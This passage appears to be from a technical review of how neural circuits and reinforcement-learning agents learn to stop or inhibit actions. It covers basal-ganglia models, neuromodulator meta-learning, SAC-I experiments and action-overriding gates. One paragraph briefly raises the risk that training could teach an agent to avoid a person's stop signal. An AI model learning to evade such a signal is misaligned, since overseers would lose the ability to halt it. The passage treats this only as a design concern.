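2. The stop signal excites the inferior frontal layer, which excites the subthalamic nucleus. The output cells then block all movements, unless the superior colliculus has already crossed its threshold.
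3. The prefrontal layer combines the stop signal with the location of the stimulus and excites the NoGo cells for that movement. They remain active after the subthalamic nucleus has returned to normal, so the movement does not restart.

Like people, the network stopped less often as the stop-signal delay grew, and the responses it failed to stop were faster on average than ordinary go responses. Its subthalamic nucleus reacted to the stop signal about equally strongly whether or not the network stopped. The output cells did differ, because on failed trials an early Go signal had silenced them despite the subthalamic surge. Wiecki and Frank conclude that failures came mostly from variation in the go process, while the stop process took a fairly constant time, which is close to the simplest version of the race model.

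They then weakened the connection from the inferior frontal layer to the subthalamic nucleus, which carries the stop command. SSRT became longer, and the network needed the signal to come earlier in order to stop. Damage to the subthalamic nucleus also lengthened SSRT, as did a lower gain in the frontal cells. Gain determines how sharply a cell responds to its input:

y = gx / (gx + 1)

Here y is the cell's output, g is the gain, and x is how far the cell's internal activity exceeds its threshold. When x is 0.1, a gain of 100 gives an output of 0.91 and a gain of 10 gives 0.5, so the same stop signal produces a much weaker command at the lower gain. Wiecki and Frank use low gain to represent a shortage of noradrenaline, a chemical involved in alertness. Atomoxetine, a drug that increases noradrenaline, improves stopping in people.

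More dopamine made the network respond faster to the go cue but hardly changed its SSRT. Strengthening the connection from the cortex to the striatum also left SSRT unchanged. Raising the resting activity of the inferior frontal layer slowed go responses but shortened SSRT. In this model, only changes to the stopping pathway improved cancellation, which may help explain why SSRT fell so little in Doekemeijer and colleagues' experiments.

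The model is evidence about how a finished circuit could stop an action, but not about how an agent would learn to do so, because Wiecki and Frank wrote the task rules into its connections by hand. They point out that people can do these tasks from instructions, without a learning period. They aimed to reproduce patterns in the human and animal data rather than exact figures, so the size of each effect means less than its direction.

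More recent circuit models have also left learning out of the stop-signal task. In an example from Clapp and colleagues, the software injects the stop signal directly into the subthalamic nucleus and into a group of cells in the external globus pallidus that connect back to the striatum. Their toolkit includes a dopamine-based learning rule, but that rule is for tasks in which the agent chooses between options. Giossi et al. (2024) simulated reactive inhibition with a similar network, in which an action begins once cells in the thalamus, the next structure in the chain, fire 30 times a second. Their reaction times exclude the movement itself, so they don't measure how long a moving body would take to stop.

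### Learning to obey a hold signal

An agent that learns to stop needs suitable learning parameters. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion*, Doya (1999) observed that human experts usually had to set these by trial and error, which kept most learning robots in the laboratory. Doya later proposed that the brain adjusts these parameters itself, using four chemicals that act widely across it.

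| Chemical | What it represents in the theory | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Reward prediction error, δ | The last outcome was better than expected |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Later rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices are less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, η | New experience changes estimates faster |

In a standard reinforcement-learning agent, the four quantities appear in these equations:

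δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

The first two equations make the same kind of correction as Q-learning, but to V(s), the value of a state. The third turns the values of the available actions into probabilities, where the sum is over every action b.

Each parameter can affect stopping. Raising β makes choices less random, but this helps the agent stop only once it has learned what the hold signal means. Suppose that after the signal, an agent values holding at 0.6 and continuing at 0.4. It holds 55 per cent of the time with β at 1 and 98 per cent with β at 20. If the two values are reversed, as they might be after training on the task alone, raising β from 1 to 20 cuts the holding rate from 45 per cent to 2 per cent.

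The learning rate, η, determines how soon the agent learns to cancel an action. If the agent values continuing at 1 and gets no reward each time it ignores the signal, that value falls below 0.5 after seven failures when η is 0.1, and after two when η is 0.5. However, a high learning rate also makes the agent overreact to chance outcomes. The discount factor, γ, matters if the reward for holding comes late. A reward of 1 that arrives after ten steps is worth 0.35 when γ is 0.9 and 0.90 when γ is 0.99, so an agent with the lower γ would prefer an immediate reward of 0.5.

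Robertazzi and colleagues built an agent based on this theory in *Brain-inspired meta-reinforcement learning cognitive control in conflictual inhibition decision-making task*. The agent uses meta-learning, in which one learning process tunes another. Its inner learning system consists of interacting parts modelled on areas of the cortex and the basal ganglia. The outer system adjusts the inner system's learning parameters, using update rules that imitate the dynamics of the four chemicals.

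The agent performed a no-go task, in which a hold signal appeared before the movement began, and a stop-signal task, in which the signal appeared after an unpredictable delay, once the movement had started. After a short learning phase, it could stop in both tasks. Robertazzi and colleagues report that overall accuracy and correct inhibition increased significantly and that the stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) became shorter.

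In the agent's stop-signal task, the delay before the stop signal ran from the start of the action, whereas in the usual human version it runs from the go cue, and a person who stops successfully has often not yet moved. The agent's stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) may therefore measure how fast it can interrupt a movement more than how fast it can cancel a plan, so it is unsafe to compare it directly with the human figure of about 200 ms.

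The 2022 agent was open-loop: serotonin influenced dopamine release, but the two did not regulate each other. Federica Robertazzi's doctoral thesis, *Brain-inspired meta-learning for response inhibition during decision-making in artificial agents*, describes a second study that closed the loop. This work also led to a 2025 article in the *International Journal of Neural Systems*. In the closed-loop agent, serotonin and dopamine interact continuously, and their levels adapt to what the agent still needs to learn. This agent outperformed the open-loop version on correct inhibition, SSRT and accuracy in the stop-signal task.

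Research on mice gives some support for linking dopamine and serotonin. According to The Transmitter's *Dopamine gas pedal and serotonin brake team up to accelerate learning*, the two act in opposition while mice learn that a stimulus predicts a reward. The mice learned faster and performed more reliably when researchers boosted dopamine and reduced serotonin at the same time. However, the mice did not have to cancel an action in that experiment.

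The closed-loop result suggests that feedback between the two chemicals helps this design. Both versions share the same brain-inspired architecture, though, so comparing them can't show whether a simpler agent would learn to stop just as well. The most useful comparison would be with an ordinary agent that received the same hold signal and had fixed but carefully chosen learning parameters.

*Mood Swings* (2025) applied a simpler form of the same idea to deep actor-critic agents. One dopamine-like number scales the learning signal, and two serotonin-like numbers control exploration and the evaluation of risk. Together, the three numbers shift the agent between higher performance and greater safety. They change how cautious the agent is in general, which is closer to proactive inhibition than to cancelling an action when a signal appears.

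### Inhibition without a stop signal

In other brain-inspired agents, "inhibition" refers to how parts of the network influence one another, and its effect on behaviour can be quite different from stopping. Chelu and Precup (2025), in *Excitatory-Inhibitory Dynamics in Adaptive Decision-Making*, gave a reinforcement-learning agent two numbers for each option. The excitatory number Q_E tracks expected reward, and the inhibitory number Q_I accumulates recent prediction errors:

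Q_E ← (1 − η)Q_E + ηR − w Q_I

Q_I ← (1 − η)Q_I + η(R − Q_E)

R is the reward and w is the strength of the inhibitory feedback. The feedback inhibits the same option when w is positive and its competitor when w is negative.

Suppose an option has always given a reward of 1 and now gives none, with η at 0.1, Q_E at 1 and Q_I at 0. After one unrewarded choice, Q_E is 0.9 and Q_I is −0.1, if both updates use the old values. After a second, Q_E is 0.81 without inhibitory feedback, 0.86 if the feedback strength w is 0.5, and 0.76 if w is −0.5. The agent therefore loses its old preference more slowly when w is positive and faster when w is negative.

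Chelu and Precup tested the agent on reversal learning, in which the rewarded option changes. Inhibiting the same option made learning more stable when the agent's choices depended strongly on Q_E, but hindered it when they depended only weakly on Q_E. With strong dependence, inhibiting the competitor sped up adaptation but risked instability.

The experiment is therefore about how fast a go policy fades once it is no longer rewarded. Stopping on a signal is different because the agent must suppress an action that will still be worth taking on the next trial. If each stop trial lowered the action's value, the agent would gradually lose the skill it was meant to keep.

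Chelu and Precup also trained recurrent neural networks, which carry information from one step to the next, on a series of choice problems with uncertain rewards. Some networks had separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, as the brain does. Of these, the networks with broad inhibitory connections learned very slowly and gave inconsistent results, while those with strictly local inhibition performed only about as well as ordinary recurrent networks.

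*A generalized reinforcement learning based deep neural network agent model* (Nair, Muddapu and colleagues, 2023) came closer to a stopping task. Its deep network compresses an image into 64 numbers and passes them to a memory layer, half of it modelled on Go cells and half on NoGo cells. The network uses Q-learning to learn whether to respond. In one task, it must respond to green rockets, which make up a third of the test images, and withhold its response to other colours. The discount factor is zero, so each decision depends only on the immediate reward.

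This is a go/no-go task, so the network only has to withhold an action. Unlike those in Frank's model, the NoGo-type cells promote exploration by driving a group of oscillating cells that add randomness to the agent's choices.

### Does the biology improve on a plain gate?

The models differ in how much their designers built in and how much they learned from reward.

| Model | Design | Learned from reward | Stop signal |
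|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Hand-built circuit | Which response to make | None |
| Wiecki and Frank | Hand-built circuit | Nothing in these simulations | Yes |
| Clapp and colleagues | Hand-built circuit of spiking cells | Choices between options | Yes, injected into the circuit |
| Robertazzi and colleagues | Brain-inspired learning system with self-adjusting parameters | To react to the hold signal | Yes |
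| Chelu and Precup | Simple value learner and recurrent networks | Which option pays | None |
| Nair and colleagues | Deep network with brain-inspired layers | When to respond or withhold | No-go images only |

The obvious alternative is a plain learned gate, a small network that receives the observation and outputs the probability of blocking the go policy's action. For a clear stop signal, the gate could be very simple and would not need separate chemicals, oscillating cells or a model of the striatum.

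The circuit's most useful addition is its timing, with a fast pause that holds back every action while a slower process works out whether a particular one should stay blocked. This could help an agent that needs several steps to fully assess a situation. One simple way to copy it would be to block all actions for a few steps after any unexpected observation and let a second network decide what happens next.

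The pause also has a drawback. Wiecki and Frank argue that the inferior frontal cortex responds to any striking event, whether or not the task calls for stopping. People do slow down after rare, irrelevant events, and an agent with the same design would be mildly over-inhibited. A brief unnecessary pause does little harm in a laboratory task, but the lander would lose height each time its engines cut out.

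Some theoretical work supports learning Go and NoGo values separately. *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency* describes an agent with one critic and two actors. Better-than-expected outcomes strengthen an action in the first actor and weaken it in the second, and worse-than-expected outcomes do the reverse. Simulated dopamine then shifts the balance between the actors according to how rewarding the environment has been. The paper argues that this improves learning and choice, but choosing well between options is a different skill from cancelling an action partway through.

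So far, engineers have little reason to copy the brain in detail. Detailed models have been more useful in neuroscience, where they predict the effects of drugs and brain damage. One such prediction, that dopamine should hardly affect stop-signal reaction time (SSRT), agrees with studies of Parkinson's patients taking levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine.

How the stop command enters the circuit may matter more than the biology around it. In Wiecki and Frank's network, a fixed connection links the signal to the brake, so the network needs no reward for stopping. Robertazzi and colleagues' agent had to learn what the hold signal meant, so whether it responds correctly depends on its training. A designer who wanted an agent to obey a person could also use a fixed connection, but would have to keep later training from weakening it or teaching the agent to avoid the signal.

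## How does soft actor-critic with inhibitory networks work, and what did it achieve?

Ide and colleagues also borrowed from the neuroscience of stopping, but they copied far less of the brain than the circuit models do. They added a second critic to soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm, and this critic learns what the agent should do when a hazard appears. Their version, SAC-I, changes only how the actor learns. After training, no other part of the agent can block the actor's actions.

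### Soft actor-critic and its temperature

An agent that always takes the action it currently values most may never discover a better one. Soft actor-critic (SAC), first described in *Soft Actor-Critic*, therefore trains the agent to earn reward while acting as randomly as it can. In the version by Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, the agent maximises

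Σ E[ r_t + α H(π(·|s_t)) ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and π(·|s_t) is the probabilities the actor assigns to its possible actions. H is their entropy, the average of −log π(a|s_t), which is higher when the choices are more spread out. The temperature α sets how much entropy counts relative to reward. When α is zero, only reward counts. The temperature is the inverse of β in Doya's theory, so lowering it makes the agent's choices less random.

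The critic learns by reducing its squared prediction error on transitions from the replay buffer:

J_Q = E[ ½ ( Q(s, a) − ( r + γ V̄(s′) ) )² ]

V(s′) = E[ Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′) ]

This resembles the Q-learning correction, but uses an action drawn from the current actor instead of the best available action, and adds the entropy bonus. The bar over V marks a slowly changing copy of the critic, which keeps the target steady. In the bomb experiments, each update moved the copy 0.1 per cent of the way towards the current critic. Ide and colleagues also built each critic as a pair of networks, because a single network tends to overestimate values.

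The actor learns by reducing

J_π = E[ α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) ]

The Q term pushes the actor towards actions with high values, and the other term keeps it from settling on one action too early. The formula contains no reward, so the actor learns about rewards only through the critic. As long as the critic assigns a high value to descending onto a bomb, training will keep pushing the actor to descend.

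A fixed temperature is hard to choose because the right setting depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the best policy for an ordinary agent would stay the same, but a SAC agent would act much less randomly. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore let the algorithm adjust the temperature by reducing

J_α = E[ −α log π(a|s) − α H₀ ]

where H₀ is a target for the entropy. When the actor's entropy is below the target, α rises and the actor becomes more random. When it is above the target, α falls.

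According to *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024), the usual target entropy is minus the number of action dimensions, which would be −2 for the lander's two throttle settings. Ide and colleagues list a target of −3. Entropy can be negative when actions are continuous. A target of −3 corresponds roughly to varying each throttle over 11 per cent of its range, compared with 18 per cent for −2, so the lander had to fly slightly more precisely than SAC agents usually do.

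### Two critics for one actor

Retraining plain SAC on the bomb task requires correcting a critic that has learned to assign high value to descent. SAC-I keeps that critic for the situations it already handles and trains a new one for the others.

It first divides the possible states into regular states, labelled R, and inhibitory states, labelled I. On the lander task, the inhibitory states are those in which the bomb matters. The go critic, Q_R, keeps its weights from the original training. The stop critic, Q_I, starts from scratch. Each has its own replay buffer, D_R or D_I, and its own loss:

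J_Qk = E[ ½ ( Q_k(s, a) − ( r_k + γ V̄(s′) ) )² ], for k = R or I, with (s, a) drawn from D_k

The two critics can also learn from different rewards. In some runs, the stop critic learned from a penalty for being near the bomb, while the go critic still learned from the landing reward. The go critic keeps learning, but only from regular states, so a collision doesn't directly lower the values it has learned for a clear descent.

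In the earlier example of Q-learning near a bomb, the agent valued descent at 80 and hovering at 40, so it took two collisions for the value of descent to fall below that of hovering. If a new stop critic instead values both at 0, one collision at the same learning rate of 0.1 lowers the value of descent to −15, which is below that of hovering. Real networks don't start at zero, and they learn from batches, but the example shows why a critic with no previously learned values can respond to a hazard sooner.

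Separate buffers also help because they let the stop critic train on a full batch of bomb transitions at every update. These transitions are rare in a shared buffer full of old experience.

SAC-I also has two temperatures, α_R and α_I, and adjusts each one using states of its own type. Both have the same entropy target, so the algorithm doesn't require extra exploration near bombs. Having two lets each temperature suit the size of its own critic's values. With a shared temperature, the actor could meet the target on average by being very random in one type of state and hardly random in the other.

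The actor then learns from both critics:

J′_π = Σ over k = R, I of E[ α_k log π(a|s) − Q_k(s, a) ], with s drawn from the states of type k

Only one critic directly affects the actor in any one state. In an inhibitory state, the stop critic replaces the go critic, so the actor isn't directly influenced by the high value the go critic gives to descent. Some other methods add up the values from several critics, which would let a large landing reward outweigh a collision penalty.

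How SAC-I handles transitions between the two types of state is less clear. After steering around a bomb, the lander may return to a regular state, where the go critic has learned that landing has a high value. The stop critic needs that information to learn that the detour leads somewhere good. But the published loss writes the value of the next state as V̄(s′), without specifying which critic supplies it. If the stop critic used its own estimate, it would rely on values for states it never trains on. Anyone reimplementing SAC-I would have to decide which critic to use.

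### Choosing which critic applies

The method needs a way to classify each state as regular or inhibitory. The simplest is an inhibition rule that the designer writes by hand. Ide and colleagues tried several. One applied the stop critic when the lander was above the bomb and within 0.3 units of its centre, on a screen 2 units wide. Another applied it whenever a bomb appeared.

Under the second rule, every state after the bomb appears is inhibitory as long as the bomb remains on the screen, so the stop critic has to learn how to land as well as how to avoid the bomb. In these episodes, the go critic covers only the descent before the bomb appears.

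The alternative is an inhibitory policy, a separate learning agent with its own critics. It can work as a switch between the go and stop critics, or as a dial that adjusts how strongly an inhibitory reward counts. The full procedure is:

1. Load the networks from the original training, add a stop critic, and set up two replay buffers.
2. At each step, let the actor choose an action, and observe the reward and the next state.
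3. Use the rule or the inhibitory policy to classify the state, and store the transition in the matching buffer.
4. At each update, draw a batch from the buffers and train both critics and both temperatures.
5. Train the actor with the combined loss.
6. If there is an inhibitory policy, train it and its critics too.

Because of the order of steps 2 and 3, the actor has already acted when the inhibitory policy classifies the state, so the classification can't affect the reward for that step. It can affect only later rewards, by changing what the actor learns. Ide and colleagues train the inhibitory policy with the standard SAC losses, which link each choice to the rewards that follow it in the episode and are poorly suited to capturing such a slow, indirect effect. A comparison with a switch that classified states at random would show how much the inhibitory policy learns.

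After training, an engineer could delete the critics, buffers, temperatures and inhibitory policy without changing the agent's behaviour. The actor receives the bomb's coordinates as part of its input and has to respond to them correctly by itself. The finished agent is therefore as fast and simple as an ordinary one, but it has no backup if the actor fails to recognise a hazard. A gate that ran alongside the actor could still block the action in that case.

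### The lander and the bomb

In the bomb experiments, the bomb is a box about a tenth as wide as the screen. Its centre is between 0.1 and 0.5 units above the ground, and the bomb appears when the lander has descended to a height between 0.9 and 1.1 units. The lander is therefore at least 0.4 units above the bomb's centre when it first receives the coordinates. Ide and colleagues report the average return over the last 100 episodes.

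| Agent | Training with bombs in 50% of episodes |
|---|---|
| SAC from scratch | Learned the task after more than 1.25 million steps |
| Retrained SAC | Began to avoid the bomb at about 300,000 steps and mostly completed the task by 500,000 |
| Retrained SAC-I | Reached an average return of 200 after about 300,000 steps |

These figures suggest that SAC-I needed about 40 per cent fewer steps than retrained SAC, but the comparison is inexact because one milestone is an average return and the other is a description of when the agent could mostly do the task.

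Ide and colleagues also tested simpler versions of SAC-I. One had two critics but a single buffer and a single temperature, and another had separate buffers but a single temperature. The full version learned fastest, so the separate buffers and temperatures contributed. They did not test an agent with one critic and two buffers. If it learned as quickly as SAC-I, the advantage would come from practising with the bomb more often, and the second critic would be unnecessary.

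The experiments then varied how often the bomb appeared. SAC-I reached an average return of 200 after about 200,000 steps with bombs in 25 per cent of episodes, 300,000 with bombs in 50 per cent, and 600,000 with bombs in 75 per cent. The same average return is a stricter test when bombs are common, so these step counts may overstate how much harder frequent bombs make avoidance to learn. Suppose a safe landing earns 230 points after deductions and an episode with a collision totals −100. An agent can then average 200 while colliding in 9 per cent of all episodes. The table shows the corresponding collision rates in episodes that contain a bomb.

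| Bomb frequency | Steps for SAC-I to average 200 | Collisions allowed in bomb episodes (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 200,000 | 36% |
| 50% | 300,000 | 18% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 12% |

An agent could therefore pass at the lowest frequency while hitting more than a third of the bombs. A separate collision rate for bomb episodes would have shown how well the agent had learned to avoid bombs.

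Plain SAC's performance dropped early on but eventually converged with SAC-I's at all three frequencies. The gap was largest at 50 per cent. Ide and colleagues think this is because the agents learned different strategies. When bombs were frequent, plain SAC slowed down from the start of the descent. SAC-I kept its usual landing strategy and dodged the bomb when it appeared.

In the terms used for human stopping, plain SAC relied on proactive inhibition and SAC-I on reactive inhibition. People in Doekemeijer and colleagues' experiments behaved more like plain SAC. If this description of the two strategies is right, SAC-I does less damage to the original skill, because the lander doesn't fly cautiously when there is no bomb. Measuring how fast the lander descended before any bomb appeared would test this directly, but the reported results are average returns.

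**Reward shaping.** The first agents received an extra penalty that grew as they approached the bomb. Designers call such additions reward shaping, and use them to give an agent guidance before it reaches a major success or failure. At a distance d from the bomb's centre, the penalty was

−10,000 × (d − 0.3)⁴

Within the 0.3-unit range, this comes to −1 at a distance of 0.2, −16 at 0.1 and −81 at the centre. Plain SAC learned faster without this shaping, so the 40 per cent saving overstates the advantage of SAC-I. But SAC-I learned at about the same speed with or without it, and performed better than both versions of plain SAC.

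SAC-I also improved with a gentler form of shaping, while plain SAC did not. When the lander was above the bomb and within 0.2 units of it horizontally, this shaping penalised it for being there, tilting and moving fast. The result is some of the better evidence for a separate stop critic, because it suggests that a designer can add guidance about a hazard without disturbing what the agent has learned about landing.

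The hand-written rule, which switches critics whenever a bomb appears, gives SAC-I information that plain SAC has to discover, so Ide and colleagues also trained an agent with a learned inhibitory policy. This agent performed as well as the one with the hand-written rule and better than plain SAC, so the advantage doesn't depend on the rule. But the lander is an easy case for learning when to inhibit. The bomb's four coordinates are dummy negative numbers until it appears, so a network can detect it from the change in those numbers alone. A hazard that looked like part of the normal scene would be a harder test.

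Ide and colleagues compare the experiment to the stop-signal task, but they didn't control the delay the way a stop-signal experiment does. The bomb always appeared within the same narrow band of heights, so the results can't show how late it could appear before the agent failed to avoid it. Ide and colleagues also don't report a stop-signal reaction time (SSRT) or a separate measure of false stops.

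No person gives the lander a command, either. A designer could adapt SAC-I to commands by classifying every state that contains a command as inhibitory and rewarding the agent for complying. The actor would then learn to obey because of that reward. Ide and colleagues didn't test this.

### The walker that stood still

The second set of experiments used *BipedalWalker*, a simulated robot with two legs, each with two joints. It has to reach the end of a track without wasting energy. The robot senses its own movements and scans the ground ahead with ten laser beams. It earns more than 300 points for completing the track and loses 100 for falling. The easy version has no obstacles, while the hardcore version has blocks to climb over and holes to avoid, which the robot can't detect until its sensors reach them.

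Ide and colleagues trained three plain SAC agents on the easy track and kept the best one, which averaged more than 300 points after about half a million steps. They then retrained it on the hardcore track five times, for 5,000 episodes each, changing only the random seed. Because every run began with the same trained agent, the differences between runs show how much retraining varies but not how much the result depends on the starting agent.

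With the usual penalty for falling, the retrained SAC agent often stopped in front of a block and stayed there. A simple example shows how this over-inhibition can arise. Suppose the agent loses 0.05 points for each step it stands still, which adds up to about 5 points with a discount factor of 0.99, and that it gains another 100 points if it crosses the block but loses 100 if it falls. Trying to cross is then worthwhile only if the chance of falling is below about 52 per cent. A robot that has never climbed a block will fall much more often than that, so it scores better by standing still. It then gets no practice at climbing, so it never becomes less likely to fall.

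Ide and colleagues removed the reward's penalty for falling and added a penalty for being stuck. To calculate the new penalty, they sum the rewards from the current step and the five before it. If the total is negative, they add it to the current reward. The robot in the example would lose 0.35 points instead of 0.05 for each step it stands still, or about 35 points in all. Both changes were necessary. An agent without the penalty for being stuck also failed to learn the task, even with no penalty for falling.

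On the lander task, the inhibitory network teaches the agent to abandon its planned path. On the walker task, its usual role is reversed, and it helps to evaluate a penalty that pushes the agent out of a standstill. Ide and colleagues call episodes on the hardcore track "stop trials", but a robot that stops there has failed. The walker experiments therefore provide evidence about learning a harder skill without losing an easier one, but little evidence about obeying a stop signal.

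As evidence about learning, they are stronger than the lander experiments. Ide and colleagues compared plain SAC, SAC-I with a fixed penalty for being stuck, and SAC-I with an inhibitory policy that learned how heavily to weigh that penalty:

r_I = r₀ + w × r_stuck − r_fall

Here r₀ is the ordinary reward, w is the learned weight, and subtracting r_fall removes the penalty for falling. On the hardcore track alone, the agent with the learned weight did best.

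The agents differed more when the easy and hardcore tracks alternated at random. Only the SAC-I agents learned to complete the hardcore episodes, although plain SAC received the same reward as the SAC-I agent with the fixed penalty. Plain SAC could still walk on the easy track. The task was harder to learn when a smaller share of episodes was hardcore, because the agent had less practice with obstacles.

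The learned weight also made training more stable. When 90 per cent of episodes had hardcore tracks, the average standard deviation of the reward was 27.5 with the learned weight and 47.5 with the fixed penalty. When 70 per cent had them, the figures were 31.7 and 56.3.

In another test, SAC-I started without any earlier training and faced hardcore tracks in 90 per cent of episodes. It eventually learned both tracks, but it needed more than a million steps to complete the easy one, which the retrained SAC-I agent could complete from the beginning. Plain SAC trained from scratch learned only the easy track. SAC-I can therefore help even when there is no earlier skill to protect, which suggests that part of its advantage comes from dividing a difficult task between two critics.

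### The drone

In *Soft Actor Critic with Inhibitory Networks for Retraining UAV Controllers Faster*, Choi, Filter and colleagues (2022) applied SAC-I to a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors. They aimed to combine reinforcement learning for navigation with a conventional PID controller for low-level flight. A PID controller is a widely used formula that corrects a machine's movement according to the size, history and rate of change of its error.

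In a go episode, the drone starts just above the ground at (0, 0, 0.11) and has to rise to (0, 0, 0.7) and hover there. In a stop episode, an obstacle appears at a random time after the start, and the drone has to avoid it and still reach the target, so "stopping" means taking a detour, as it does for the lander.

Choi and colleagues report that SAC-I learned the new task up to five times faster than standard SAC. That best case comes from a task in which the original flight is a short vertical climb. They compared the agents by average reward and by cumulative success, which counts all the successes so far. Cumulative success is useful if failed attempts are expensive, as they would be with a real drone. But an agent that learns early keeps its lead even after the other agent has become just as reliable, so the measure can't show which one is better at the end.

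The drone study extends the result to a different simulator and machine, but it isn't an independent replication because Ide co-wrote it. Neither a replication by another group nor a test of SAC-I on a physical robot appears to have been published since.

More recent work on stopping in deep reinforcement learning has addressed other problems. *The Courage to Stop* (2025), for example, introduced Learn to Stop, which ends unpromising training episodes early to save training time, not in response to an external signal. It compares the critic's current estimate with a threshold based on recent experience, and adjusts the threshold so that the agent doesn't abandon unfamiliar situations from which it could learn.

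### Does SAC-I work by preventing forgetting?

Both papers on SAC-I explain SAC-I's advantage partly by interference between old and new skills. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, an agent loses an old skill as it learns a new one. Other studies of SAC confirm that this happens, but also suggest the lander was fairly well protected from it.

*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained SAC on four parking tasks in turn, for 500,000 steps each. The agent kept its skill at the first task until about step 1.25 million, halfway through the third task. It retained old skills as long as its replay buffer held enough examples of them. In the bomb experiments, the buffer could hold a million transitions and a typical run lasted about 500,000 steps, so early experience stayed in it. Episodes without bombs also gave the lander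 regular practice at its original task. These two conditions may explain why plain SAC recovered from its early drop and eventually caught up.

SAC-I might have a larger advantage if the original task disappeared during retraining, because plain SAC can then forget much of what it has learned. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026), a simulated running robot trained in a series of environments with different physical conditions. Across 20 repeats, SAC retained an average of 34 per cent of its earlier performance in the environments it had left behind.

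The same study shows that retention is not enough to judge a method. Its own agent, which stores specialists for different conditions, retained 116 per cent of its earlier performance but scored 2,000 points in the first environment. SAC scored 4,353 there even after losing half of its original return. For SAC-I, the equivalent check would compare its return on bomb-free landings with plain SAC's before, during and after retraining.

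It is also uncertain whether the critic is the best part of the agent to protect. Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on 100 pairs of tasks for a simulated robot arm, with ten random seeds. They measured how much each part of the trained agent helped with the second task. On their scale, 0 means the agent learned no faster than from scratch, and 1 means perfect performance from the first step. Reusing the critic scored 0.20, using the old policy to explore 0.09, and reusing the actor 0.06. All three together scored 0.35.

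These results support keeping a trained critic and letting it continue to learn, as SAC-I does. When Wołczyk and colleagues froze all of the critic except its last layer, the score fell to −1.29, and learning was slower than from scratch in all 100 pairs.

It is less clear how a stop critic should start. Ide and colleagues started it from scratch on the lander task and with the old critic's weights on the walker tasks, but they didn't compare the two approaches on the same task. In the robot-arm experiments, reusing an old critic unchanged sped up learning in 41 pairs and slowed it down in 19. A copy of the lander's go critic would already have useful information about flying, but it would also assign a high value to descending onto the bomb.

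For longer series of tasks, Wołczyk and colleagues found that limiting how much the critic could change usually didn't help. Training the actor to imitate its own earlier behaviour on old tasks worked better. Their best agent also used old policies for exploration, and it succeeded on 87 per cent of tasks, compared with 80 per cent for the best previous method. An engineer could similarly keep one critic for the lander and train the actor to imitate its original landings whenever there was no bomb. That agent would be a stronger baseline for SAC-I than plain SAC, and it would need neither a stop critic nor a rule for switching between critics.

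## How can a gate override the agent's action while it runs?

SAC-I leaves the finished actor without a backup, but a gate can provide one. It gives a score to each action the go policy proposes, and if the score is too high, a different action goes ahead:

executed action = a if score(s, a) ≤ threshold, otherwise a′

Here a is the proposed action and a′ is its replacement. Researchers have built gates of this form around four different scores.

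| Gate | Score | Threshold | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option interruption | Expected gain from switching to another behaviour | Zero | The other behaviour |
| Human-trained blocker | Predicted chance that a person would veto the action | Chosen by the designer | A safer action |
| Recovery policy | Estimated risk of a future accident | The risk the designer accepts | An action that lowers the risk |
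| Lazy agent | Expected gain from overriding a default policy | The cost of taking control | The best action |

### Interrupting a behaviour partway through

An option is a behaviour that usually lasts several steps. It has a rule for where it can begin, a policy to follow and a rule for when it ends. The lander could have one option for descending to the pad and another for steering around a bomb. An agent that treats options as indivisible follows each one to its end, like a robot working through an action chunk. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) showed that the agent can do better by reconsidering at every step. It should interrupt option o in state s when

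Q(s, o) < V(s)

Q(s, o) is the return the agent can expect if it continues with option o until it ends. V(s) is the return it can expect if it chooses again now. The gate needs no separate training, because an agent that has learned to choose between options already has these values.

If the values are exact, interruption can't lower the expected return. Suppose the agent allows interruption only during its current option and finishes every later option. If it never meets the condition for interrupting, it acts as it would have without interruption. If it interrupts in state s, its expected return from there is V(s) instead of Q(s, o), and it interrupts only when V(s) is higher. Allowing interruption during one option therefore can't lower the expected return. The same argument applies to each later option, so allowing interruption throughout can't lower it either.

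In one of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crosses an open area using seven controllers, each of which heads straight for its own landmark. Travelling from landmark to landmark takes 600 steps. With interruption, the agent can switch controllers before reaching a landmark, so it cuts corners and needs 474 steps. The best possible route takes 425. In another example, one controller brings a sliding mass to rest at position 1 and another brings it to rest at position 2. Reaching position 2 takes over 200 steps if the mass must first stop at position 1, and 121 with interruption. Neither example has a stop signal, and in the second, interruption removes a stop. The rule makes the agent better at its task, so the agent stops only when stopping brings more reward.

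The guarantee no longer holds when the values are estimates. If continuing is worth 80 and switching 75, but the critic estimates continuing at 72, the agent switches and loses 5 points. An unfamiliar hazard can cause the opposite error if the critic overvalues the current option, because the gate then won't interrupt it.

Sutton and colleagues took the options themselves as given. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2017), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, had the agent learn both what each option does and when it ends. A network outputs β(s), the probability that the option ends in state s, and training moves its weights in the direction

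−∇β(s) × [ Q(s, o) − V(s) ]

where ∇β(s) is the direction that increases β(s) fastest. Ending therefore becomes more likely where switching is worth more than continuing. But if the agent always chooses the best option, V(s) is the highest of the option values and the bracket can't be positive. With accurate values, training then has a reason to shorten options but never to lengthen them. Options learned from scratch do tend to collapse to single actions, as Jacq, Ferret and colleagues note in *Lazy-MDPs* (2022).

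*When Waiting Is Not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2018) proposes a deliberation cost, a penalty d for each switch between options. The term in the termination update becomes Q(s, o) − V(s) + d, so training favours ending an option only where switching is better by more than d. Suppose d is 0.05 and the best alternative is worth 1. An option worth 0.98 continues, but if a stop signal lowers its value to 0.2, the agent still learns to end it.

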